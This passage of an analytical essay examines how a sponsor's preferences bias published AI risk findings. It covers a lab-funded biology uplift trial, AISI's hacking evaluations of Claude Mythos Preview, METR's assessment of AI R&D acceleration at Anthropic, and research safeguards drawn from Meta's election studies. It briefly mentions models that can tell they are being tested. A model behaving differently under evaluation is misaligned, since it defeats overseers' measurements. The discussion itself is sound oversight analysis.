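Unlike Milgrom's salesman and Mezzetti's expert, an AI lab often doesn't know the truth, for instance when its model can tell that it is being tested. A lab may say nothing about a test because the result was inconclusive, and it may give a wide range because it has no more precise estimate.

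The models also assume that each expert has one preference, but a lab can have several. Mezzetti describes a biotechnology firm that wants to publish early research to attract financing but also to keep it secret from competitors. Similarly, a lab's sales staff might want to advertise a hacking result that its policy staff would rather keep quiet. A vague sentence in a report could be a compromise between two departments rather than an attempt to outwit the reader.

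Most importantly, a lab can choose what to test. Escudé (2023) studied a sender who decides both what to learn and what to report, and has limited ability to misreport what it learns. In equilibrium, the sender never deceives the reader about what it found, and influences the reader only by remaining "selectively ignorant". A lab that would rather not know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon can run an easy version of the test, publish the complete result, and never attempt the hard version. Even extreme scepticism about unpublished results won't uncover this, because the lab has no result to withhold.

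### Ask for the list of tests and the exact results

Readers, journalists and legislators should ask a lab for a list of all the tests it ran, including the ones it abandoned. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender that commits to one public study, then runs others in private and publishes only the results that help it. This undermines the sender's credibility only if the reader doesn't know the maximum number of private studies it could have run. If the reader does know, the sender can prove that it has hidden nothing by accounting for every one.

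A list would therefore help an honest lab persuade people, but labs still have a reason not to volunteer one. According to *Evidence and skepticism* (2025), a sender always does better when the reader believes it has less evidence, because the reader is then less suspicious that the sender is withholding some.

The list should also give the number of attempts at each test. Suppose a model succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts at a hacking task. A lab that wanted to alarm people could publish the 40 successes and only 10 failures, for an apparent success rate of 80%. A lab that wanted to reassure them could publish all 60 failures and only 15 successes, for an apparent rate of 20%. Gao shows that a sender with a lot of data can drop observations until the rest resembles a complete set from a world more favourable to the sender.

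If readers know that there were 100 attempts but not which finding the lab prefers, they can replace the first report's misleading success rate with a range of 40% to 90%. If they also know the preference, they can assume that every missing attempt went against it, and they get 40% from either report.

A list of studies doesn't make anyone publish the results, but it does tell readers which results are missing. Dai and colleagues cite a finding that only 40.9% of 4,209 drug trials with a legal duty to report results to the FDA did so on time. Editors of several leading medical journals have refused to publish sponsored drug trials unless the company registered them publicly at the start. Mezzetti sees this as a way to limit what companies can selectively disclose. A commitment to publish, made before anyone knows the result, also limits selective disclosure.

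Readers should also ask for exact results wherever a lab has given only a range or a verdict. If the lab reports that its model gave "limited" help to people planning an attack, it presumably has a figure for how much better they did with the model than without it. Confidence intervals are different because they are calculated from the data by a formula, so anyone with the data can check them.

In Mezzetti's model, an unbiased expert always conveys the truth, since he has no reason to blur it. So if a lab has an exact figure and won't disclose it, readers can suspect that the lab prefers one finding, although the refusal alone doesn't show which. The main exception is a result that would itself help an attacker. A lab has good reason to withhold the details of how a model broke into a bank, but rarely to withhold how often it succeeded.

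## Three AI risk findings assessed step by step

A sponsor's motives matter more for some findings than for others, and three findings from 2026 cover most of that range. Frontier labs helped sponsor all three.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory beginners

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI. That left open whether such knowledge would help a beginner do the work by hand, which matters for judging whether AI could help an amateur make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this question. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model how to make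 a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include those three labs, paid for the trial together with Sentinel Bio, which funds work on preventing pandemics, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran it with a senior author from METR. The participants' models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the labs presumably had to agree to this. Staff from six AI companies also helped design or run the study.

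The firewall was fairly good. Hong and colleagues registered the trial publicly before the participants started work, and registered their statistical plan before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned people to the two groups, and the staff who scored the samples didn't know which group they came from. After the study ended, the researchers cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, but they were still blinded and couldn't have known which group this would favour.

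Publication was the weakest point, because the Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the ten-member advisory board that authorised the researchers to publish. The funders also advised on the design but had no authority over it.

The labs probably preferred a finding that AI helps beginners very little, because help with biological weapons attracts few customers and invites restrictions. Sentinel Bio had more reason to welcome the opposite result, since evidence of danger makes its cause more urgent. A striking effect would also have brought the researchers more attention. A reader could put p at 0.3 and have no good argument against someone who chose 0.6.

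Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This doesn't prove that AI doesn't help. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chances by about three quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% and 40%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

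After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated the benefit of AI on a typical task at 1.42 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limits match by coincidence.) People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* emphasises this "positive trend", but a company that wanted reassurance could just as accurately quote the 5.2% and the 6.6%.

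The method for discounting published results can adjust the pooled estimate for a sponsor's influence. The pooled estimate of 1.42 is about 0.35 on a log scale, with a standard error of about 0.32. The table shows the adjusted estimate and interval if the labs' influence moved the result by 0.1 or 0.3, where p = 0 means they pushed it down and p = 1 means they pushed it up.

| Size of bias (δ) | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
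|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.57 (0.82 to 2.90) | 1.42 (0.72 to 2.70) | 1.28 (0.67 to 2.37) |
| 0.3 | 1.92 (1.00 to 3.54) | 1.42 (0.59 to 3.30) | 1.05 (0.55 to 1.94) |

Preliminary figures for commercially funded drug trials suggest a bias of about 0.1. With a bias of that size in either direction, the top row shows that some benefit is likely but the trial hasn't settled it. At 0.3, the conclusion starts to depend on the direction of the bias. If the labs pushed the result down, the interval no longer extends below 1 and AI probably helps, but if they pushed it up, the best estimate is almost no benefit.

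A bias of 0.3 would mean that the labs changed the result by about a third. Blinded scoring and a registered plan left them little room to do that in the analysis, but they had more in the design, as the sponsors of the drug and meat trials did. Beginners with four hours of training in using AI may get much less from it than a determined person would, and 40% of those who had AI never uploaded an image to it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Other choices, such as removing the safety classifiers, worked in the opposite direction.

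Running too small a trial is also the easiest way to get a reassuring result, but that seems unlikely here because the researchers chose a sample large enough to detect the effect they expected. Outside experts had similarly mistaken expectations. In a companion study, subject specialists and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

In the same forecasting project, respondents associated a fivefold benefit in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The highest limit in the table is 3.54, so whichever way the labs leaned, the trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't give beginners a fivefold benefit. It is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, who could make better use of AI's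 advice, or about the stronger models that labs have released since.

### Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous for general release because of what it could do to computer systems. Anthropic offered the model to a coalition of large technology companies and launched what Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, called a "$100+ million initiative" to protect critical software. The company had trained the model, paid for its own tests of it, and decided who else could use it.

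If a high-risk finding about hacking helps a lab, this announcement was close to ideal for Anthropic, because it advertised both the model's ability and the company's caution. Epoch AI describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no disaster followed its release.

There was also a less obvious commercial benefit. Willison (2026) reports Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as someone pays to run it, defenders must outspend attackers to stay safe. Companies that sell access to such models would profit from both groups.

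However, Anthropic gave up the income from selling the model widely, and an alarming result made governments more likely to step in. The earlier estimate of p for Anthropic's claims about hacking ability was 0.6, which is little help in deciding whether to believe this claim.

Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. To judge a claim like this, a reader needs the false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. A model that labelled every line of code as dangerous would find every real flaw but be useless to attackers and defenders. A list of genuine discoveries doesn't include this rate, and the lab chooses which ones to list.

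The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, avoided the problem by running tests in which the model either succeeds or fails. Anthropic gave it early access. As the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains, the institute's job was to find out whether the model was a real step forward, and it didn't have to judge Anthropic's motives. It reported these results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*:

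- On expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.
- In a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, it completed the whole sequence in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had done so.
- It averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.
- It failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial system.

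With only ten attempts, the 95% interval for a success rate of 3 in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%, so 30% is a rough estimate. The comparison with earlier models is firmer, because the institute has data on several models over the same 32 steps.

Anthropic's preference makes little difference to these results, because it had few ways of raising them. A lab can make a model look weaker than it is by giving testers an inferior version or too little time, but it can't easily make a model break into a simulated network that is beyond its abilities. Anthropic could have trained the model on the institute's tests, and the institute has published a description of the network simulation, but there is no sign that Anthropic did so. Success is therefore strong evidence that a model has an ability, while failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one. If Anthropic did affect the outcome, the model's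 true ability is probably higher than the counts suggest. The institute expected this too, noting that the model was still improving at the largest computing budget the institute tried.

A second test supports this. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the institute tested a newer version a month later. The new version solved the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10. The rise from 3 to 6 on the company network could be luck, but no model had solved the industrial simulation before.

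The institute has interests of its own, since it would look less necessary if it found no risks from advanced AI, and it depends on labs for early access. But a general tendency to exaggerate would raise every model's score, including older ones, and would mostly cancel out when the institute compares them. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a rival's model, both "substantially exceeded" the institute's February forecast that cyber ability would double every 4.7 months. The institute didn't know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

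People still drew different conclusions from the first set of tests. Willison thought they backed up Anthropic's claims. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that the question was still open because the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. The institute's simulations had no active defenders and didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms.

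Both can be right because they assess different claims. The claim that Mythos Preview is better at hacking than earlier models holds at p = 0, 0.5 and 1. So does the claim that it can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, which is about the strongest claim the institute was willing to make. There was no test of whether it can break into well-defended systems, so a reader has only Anthropic's word that it can.

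A success count can't settle the claim "It is too dangerous for general release", which depends on attackers, defenders and safeguards, so the reader's view of Anthropic still matters here. At p = 1 the restriction looks partly like advertising, and GPT-5.5's uneventful release counts against the restriction. At p = 0 Anthropic appears to be giving up sales because its own evidence worried it. At p = 0.5 the sensible response is to accept the claim about ability, suspend judgement on the restriction, and ask what evidence Anthropic used to decide that a filtered version wouldn't be safe enough.

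### Two messages about AI doing AI research

In September 2026, five days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which says that the public needs more information "as the world considers slowing the pace". Its headline figure was that Anthropic's model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

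Anthropic's safety documents were less alarming. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and its August risk report said its models hadn't reached it, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic paid for, ran and published all of this work.

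The two messages can both be true. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the 26% comes from a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI, running from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads", the second-highest level, means that AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said Claude had not reached the top level in any area it measured. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the remaining work.

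The 26% figure is uncertain, however. Anthropic put more than 90% of its work at or above the level just below "leads", where AI does large portions of a task under close direction. Roughly two thirds of the work is therefore at that lower level, and a slightly more generous reading of "most of a task" would move much of it up to "leads". Anthropic compiled the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties that Anthropic acknowledges.

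A high share is evidence to customers that Claude can handle demanding work and to legislators that Amodei's warning is urgent. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it "the clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up development of future models. By the time Anthropic crosses the line, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development, so crossing early would mean the company was behind on its own commitments a few weeks before selling shares. A reader might set p at 0.7 for the 26% and 0.2 for the claim that the line had not been crossed. The second isn't zero, because a crossed line would have strengthened Amodei's case for a slowdown.

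If those values are right, the first number is probably somewhat high and the second claim somewhat too reassuring. Nobody outside Anthropic has rated the work behind the 26%, so only the second claim can be compared with an outside measurement.

Anthropic invited METR to assess the acceleration of its AI R&D. METR takes no payment for such work, though it acknowledges that labs including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access and computing credits. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's researchers examined internal test scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on training and computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at around twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure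 were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty.

The most precise evidence is a benchmark index on which progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, had given 1.7. METR's 1.9 is higher because METR counted models that Anthropic hadn't released. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

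METR also reviewed the August claim directly in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version of the risk report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

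A reader would have predicted a miss in this direction from p = 0.2, but one miss is weak evidence of bias. METR's main estimate is for October, and some of the strongest models came out after the August report. thezvi points out that METR's own researchers hadn't expected much acceleration either. Anthropic may have been slow to see the acceleration, as almost everyone was.

Two earlier reviews make it less likely that an honest mistake is the full explanation. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors the labs' safety practices, argued that the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly didn't support the companies' claims. The models' test results often looked strong, he wrote, and the companies seldom explained why they considered the models safe despite those results. In May 2026 METR (2026) likewise said that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately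 support its low-risk conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially long before it could do all of it.

In all three cases, a lab's low-risk conclusion went further than its evidence. This pattern comes partly from what the reviewers chose to examine. Someone who checks a company's argument that its model is safe can find that the argument is too weak, but is unlikely to find that the company overstated the risk. Apart from the hacking tests, nobody seems to have checked the labs' alarming claims as systematically.

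METR's estimate has a sponsor's influence in it too, because Anthropic controlled the access. The scores are Anthropic's and so is the index, which is its own version of one that Epoch AI publishes. Suppose that Anthropic's influence could have moved the 1.9 by 0.3 on the log scale:

| | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up (95% interval) | 2.6 (2.0 to 3.8) | 1.9 (1.1 to 4.0) | 1.4 (1.1 to 2.1) |

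Progress has sped up in every column. Even without any bias, it is uncertain whether the speedup has reached twofold, because 2 lies within METR's original interval. With a bias this large, the answer depends on the direction of the bias. METR lists reasons the 1.9 could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research.

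Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Protecting sensitive details and not helping other developers are good reasons to redact whichever finding Anthropic preferred, so the redactions are weak evidence of its preference.

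METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. A reader who accepts those conclusions is trusting METR's judgement on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen. This takes much less trust than accepting Anthropic's own account, but more than accepting the UK institute's counts of completed attacks.

### Where the direction of bias mattered

| Claim | Did direction matter? | Independent measurement |
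|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 AI gave beginners less than fivefold help in a laboratory | No | A registered trial with blinded scoring, though labs helped to fund it |
| Mid-2025 AI gave beginners some help | Only if δ was about 0.3 or more | The same trial, which was too small to settle it |
| Mythos Preview hacks better than earlier models | No | AISI's success counts |
| Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release | Yes | None |
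| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development | Yes | None, since Anthropic's models made the ratings |
| Anthropic's progress has sped up | No | METR's assessment, using Anthropic's data |
| The speed-up has reached twofold | Yes, if δ was about 0.3 | METR's estimate, with an interval that includes 2 |

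## Choose safeguards that work whichever finding the sponsor prefers

In those three cases, arguments about a lab's motives mattered most where nobody outside the lab had taken a measurement. Whoever commissions the next study can plan for this by checking whether each safeguard still works when nobody knows which finding the sponsor prefers, since some of the most familiar ones don't.

### Safeguards that need a known direction

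A one-sided burden of proof works well for drugs. The company must show that its drug is effective, which protects patients because the company wants approval. A similar rule for frontier labs, under which a model counts as dangerous until the lab proves otherwise, would guard against false reassurance. It would do nothing about a lab that gains from a frightening result, because that lab would have nothing to prove. Legislators might still want the rule as a precaution, since a missed danger could do far more harm than a false alarm, but it would not correct that lab's bias.

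Sponsors can also try to shift the burden of proof. In the National Academies' proceedings, Bero described how the tobacco industry promoted research standards that required a larger effect to show harm than to show benefit.

Extra scrutiny of "favourable" results can make the remaining errors more lopsided if reviewers have misjudged which results the sponsor prefers. Suppose labs have published 30 false reassurances and 10 false alarms. Reviewers who think labs exaggerate danger recheck only the alarming results and catch half of the false alarms. That leaves 30 false reassurances and 5 false alarms, a ratio of 6 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. If they had suspected labs of playing down danger and rechecked only the reassuring results, 15 false reassurances and 10 false alarms would have remained. Rechecking everything leaves the fewest errors, 15 false reassurances and 5 false alarms, but takes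 more work.

Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves readers to correct for the bias, and to do that they have to know its direction and size. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested what happens when the direction is obvious. People estimated the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had been able to study it more closely. Among advisers who earned more if the estimate was high, those who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who did not, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

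*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same three researchers, examines two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate to offset how much they expect people to discount their advice, or they may feel that a warning gives them moral permission to do so.

Later experiments had mixed results. In some, advisers who had to disclose a conflict gave less biased advice. Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the objection is reasonable, because a biased researcher usually isn't lying. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and may be unnecessary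 when advisers compete for clients.

Readers may not take into account which finding a sponsor prefers, even when they know it. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments with 1,766 people in which disclosing a conflict lowered trust in advisers who gave good advice, including advice that went against their own interest. Disclosed conflicts also cut readers' trust in economics papers by an average of 30%, according to Chicago Booth's *Scholars' Conflicts of Interest Matter*.

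When p is 0.5, it is roughly right to trust a study less without asking which way it leans. In the earlier example, uncertainty about the direction cut the best estimate by about a sixth, from 0.80 to 0.67. But this response is wrong when the direction is clear, and it penalises a sponsor with good firewalls as much as one with none.

Journals should still require disclosure, because readers can't set p without knowing who the sponsor is. Many researchers seem to ignore the requirement. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) counted more than a thousand people listed on Meta's research blog as recipients of funding or fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company as a funder.

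### Meta's election studies

A direction-independent safeguard is a firewall that reduces bias even when nobody knows which finding the sponsor prefers. Most of these safeguards take a decision away from the sponsor, so what the sponsor would have decided no longer matters. A research project on Facebook and the 2020 US presidential election used several of them and shows how they can fail.

Before the experiments began, Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the outside academics or restrict their questions and conclusions. The academics agreed to preregister their studies, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and to publish them open access.

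Nyhan, Settle and colleagues ran one of the experiments, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023). For three months, they reduced the share of content that people saw from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%, and found no measurable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes among more than 23,000 people. When the first four papers came out, the company, by then called Meta, said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had had "full operational and intellectual independence".

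The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who attended more than 500 hours of meetings. He discussed the project in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Wagner considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission".

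Meta clearly wanted to show that its platforms did little harm, so the project is an easier test of the safeguards than AI risk research would be.

### Freedom to publish, agreed before the results

If the sponsor has no veto over publication, it can't suppress a result it dislikes, whichever result that is. This is especially useful when p is near 0.5, because readers then learn little from a sponsor's silence. The safeguard has almost no downside, though an AI study needs an exception for details that would help an attacker, and someone other than the lab should decide what the exception covers.

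A sponsor that can't veto a paper may still be able to veto the study's design. Meta had to approve every experiment, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, and it could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds. Wagner said that Meta also wouldn't let the academics devise and test new changes to the platform.

One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta refused. After the journal Science had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Wagner and several of the academics told Columbia Journalism Review that Meta had provided nearly all the data they requested and had not tried to influence the research.

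Written assurances aren't enough to show that a sponsor stayed out of the research. Bero described a survey of lead academic investigators on industry-funded drug trials whose papers stated that the sponsor had no role in the design or conduct. Of the investigators, 92% said the sponsor had been involved in the design, 73% in the analysis and 87% in the reporting.

Agreeing to publish before anyone has results does more than removing the sponsor's veto, because it also binds the researchers and the journal. In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan and promises to publish whatever the researchers find. This addresses a serious problem in medicine, where Bero and her colleagues found that 7 of 19 industry-sponsored trials of the drug gabapentin for nerve pain were never published.

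Registered reports fail as a safeguard if the sponsor already knows the results. Suppose a lab has privately run ten tests and offers outside researchers only the three whose results it liked. A journal would promise to publish all three whatever the researchers found, but the lab would already expect to like the findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that companies could do this, though they don't show that any company has. They have the same worry about a newer project in which Meta is giving data on teenage users to four selected research teams but not letting them request the specific content the teenagers saw.

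A frontier lab has nearly always tested its own model before outsiders get access to it, so the lab may already know roughly what a study will find. Outsiders can reduce this problem by writing new test tasks that the lab hasn't seen, and by collecting the data themselves after the journal has accepted the plan.

### A fixed analysis of a fixed system

Committing to an analysis in advance stops researchers from trying several and reporting the one they like best. In the gabapentin trials, Bero and her colleagues found selective analysis in 11 cases. Researchers should also commit to a standard of evidence, and it should be the same for good and bad news. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that when Meta's researchers studied benefits to users' well-being, they counted any result with a p-value below 0.1. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least that large if there were no real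 effect.) The election project adjusted its p-values for the number of tests it ran. People who stopped using Facebook voted for Trump 2.6% less, but the adjustment raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers didn't count it as an effect, although it would have passed the test Meta used for benefits.

Studies rarely follow their plans exactly. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, one of the election studies disclosed three dozen deviations from its plan. They write that each may have been justified but was also an opportunity to hide an unwelcome result. Disclosed deviations are much better than undisclosed ones because readers can examine them. Nyhan and colleagues listed their deviations in a supplement.

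The larger problem was that the plan didn't cover changes to Meta's algorithm. Another team on the project, led by Andrew Guess, compared Facebook's normal algorithmic feed with one that showed posts in reverse chronological order. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed. But during the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to limit election misinformation, and the team's paper didn't mention them.

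Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a different set of Meta's data to estimate that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% around that time. If the two measures were comparable, undoing that drop would cut the algorithm's apparent advantage from 41% to about 22%. They aren't fully comparable, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the periods only partly overlap. According to Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, the original research team has acknowledged that the changes could have affected its results.

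Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the episode to installing air filters in a factory only while someone measures its pollution. They call the changes secret, which is a slight overstatement because The New York Times had reported that Facebook reversed some of them. Bagchi and colleagues don't claim that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the election was reason enough to make them. But the study's preregistration bound only the researchers, so Meta was free to change what they were measuring.

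The system should stay the same throughout the study, or the sponsor should have to log every change and give the log to the researchers. This helps whichever finding the sponsor prefers, because an AI lab could make a model look safer by tightening its filters during a test, or more powerful by giving it more computing time. If the lab needs to fix a dangerous fault during the study, the researchers should report results from before and after the fix separately.

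In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the academics on the project, respond to a related criticism from other researchers. They strongly deny that Meta controlled how the project's researchers coded their variables, or that the work was part of an effort to absolve the company. They agree that companies shouldn't have so much power over access to data.

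### A written statement of what each result will mean

Before a study starts, the sponsor and the researchers can agree on and publish how they will interpret each possible result. The Meta project had no such agreement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that the first papers added to evidence that "key features of Meta's platforms alone" don't cause harmful polarisation. Some of the academics who produced the studies disagreed with Meta's interpretation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. The journal *Science* also objected, and Wagner agreed with it.

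The experiments lasted three months, took place during a presidential election, and studied existing users. Nyhan and colleagues wrote that their design couldn't capture the effects of years of Facebook use. Meta and the academics could have agreed beforehand that a null result would mean only that this change to the feed doesn't reduce polarisation within three months. Any broader claim by Clegg would then have contradicted a document Meta had signed.

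Such a statement matters most when the sponsor can turn either result to its advantage, as a lab can with a hacking test. Rules on publication and analysis protect the result itself, but this kind of sponsor exerts its influence afterwards, when it chooses which claim to attach to the number. A good statement makes the lab accept the unwelcome implication of each result along with the welcome one. For a test of a new model's hacking ability, it might look like this:

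| Success rate | What the lab will say about ability | What the lab will say about release |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | The model can attack systems like those in the test | Access needs restrictions until outsiders have tested the safeguards |
| 10% to 50% | The test hasn't settled the question | More attempts are needed before release |
| Below 10% | The model is not a notable advance in hacking | This test gives no reason for restrictions |

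The thresholds are made up, and choosing real ones would take some argument. The real thresholds would also have to reflect that failure is weaker evidence than success.

If a lab says in advance how each possible result would change its estimate of the danger, readers can check whether those statements are consistent. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is dangerous and a 40% chance that it will get a high score. If a high score would raise their estimate of the danger to 80%, any other score must lower it to 30% on average, because 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. A lab that plans to treat every possible result as evidence for the same claim is misreading at least one of them.

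The statement takes little more than a few meetings to prepare. It fails if its wording is vague, if nobody anticipated the result, or if the lab ignores the statement. It would have helped with the trial of AI for laboratory beginners, whose results readers could quote either as reassurance or as a warning.

### Pay and data

Researchers whose pay doesn't depend on the result have less reason to find what the sponsor wants. The academics on the Meta project took no money and paid for their own research assistants and public relations. Wagner notes that many researchers elsewhere couldn't afford to go without payment. A fixed fee, paid in full before the results come in, gives much of the same protection and lets poorer researchers take part.

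However, a sponsor can get favourable results without rewarding them if it hires researchers whose honest methods already tend to favour it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research on drugs for irregular heartbeats, in which companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that the drugs were safe and effective. The funding made some of those scientists prominent. On the Meta project, the two academics in charge already had ties to the company, and they could recruit only people who had worked with it through an earlier data-sharing programme.

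The sponsor should therefore have no say in who gets the money. Heiss and Freiling propose independent agencies that would collect funds from industry and decide which projects to support. Researchers would also not have to worry about whether the sponsor will hire them again.

Giving outsiders the raw data lets people with different suspicions check the same study. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, argues that advocates should be free to research policies they support if they share their data and methods for independent evaluation and are open to being wrong. The academics on the Meta project never had the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. For a later paper from the project, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Meta's team wrote the code that prepared the raw data, and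 the academics reviewed that code. Other researchers can now apply to use the project's datasets in a secure online system, according to Princeton University.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the data they receive are complete. In the earlier data-sharing programme, researchers waited almost two years for a dataset and had published several papers before anyone discovered that many users were missing. Nothing suggests that Meta left them out deliberately. The main drawback of sharing social media data is the loss of privacy, while in AI risk research it is that a record of a successful attack could teach someone how to repeat it. A secure room where approved outsiders can read the records would reduce both problems.

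### Rival teams and rival funders

Replication by a team with a different funder protects against bias in either direction, as long as the two funders don't share the bias. Replication is expensive, and outsiders may not have the access or legal permission to do it. The system may also have changed since the original study, so an AI lab would have to keep the tested version available.

Bryan et al. (2019), in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate*, show that the replicating team's choices can produce a misleading failure to replicate. Replicators who hope to embarrass a lab should therefore register their plan too.

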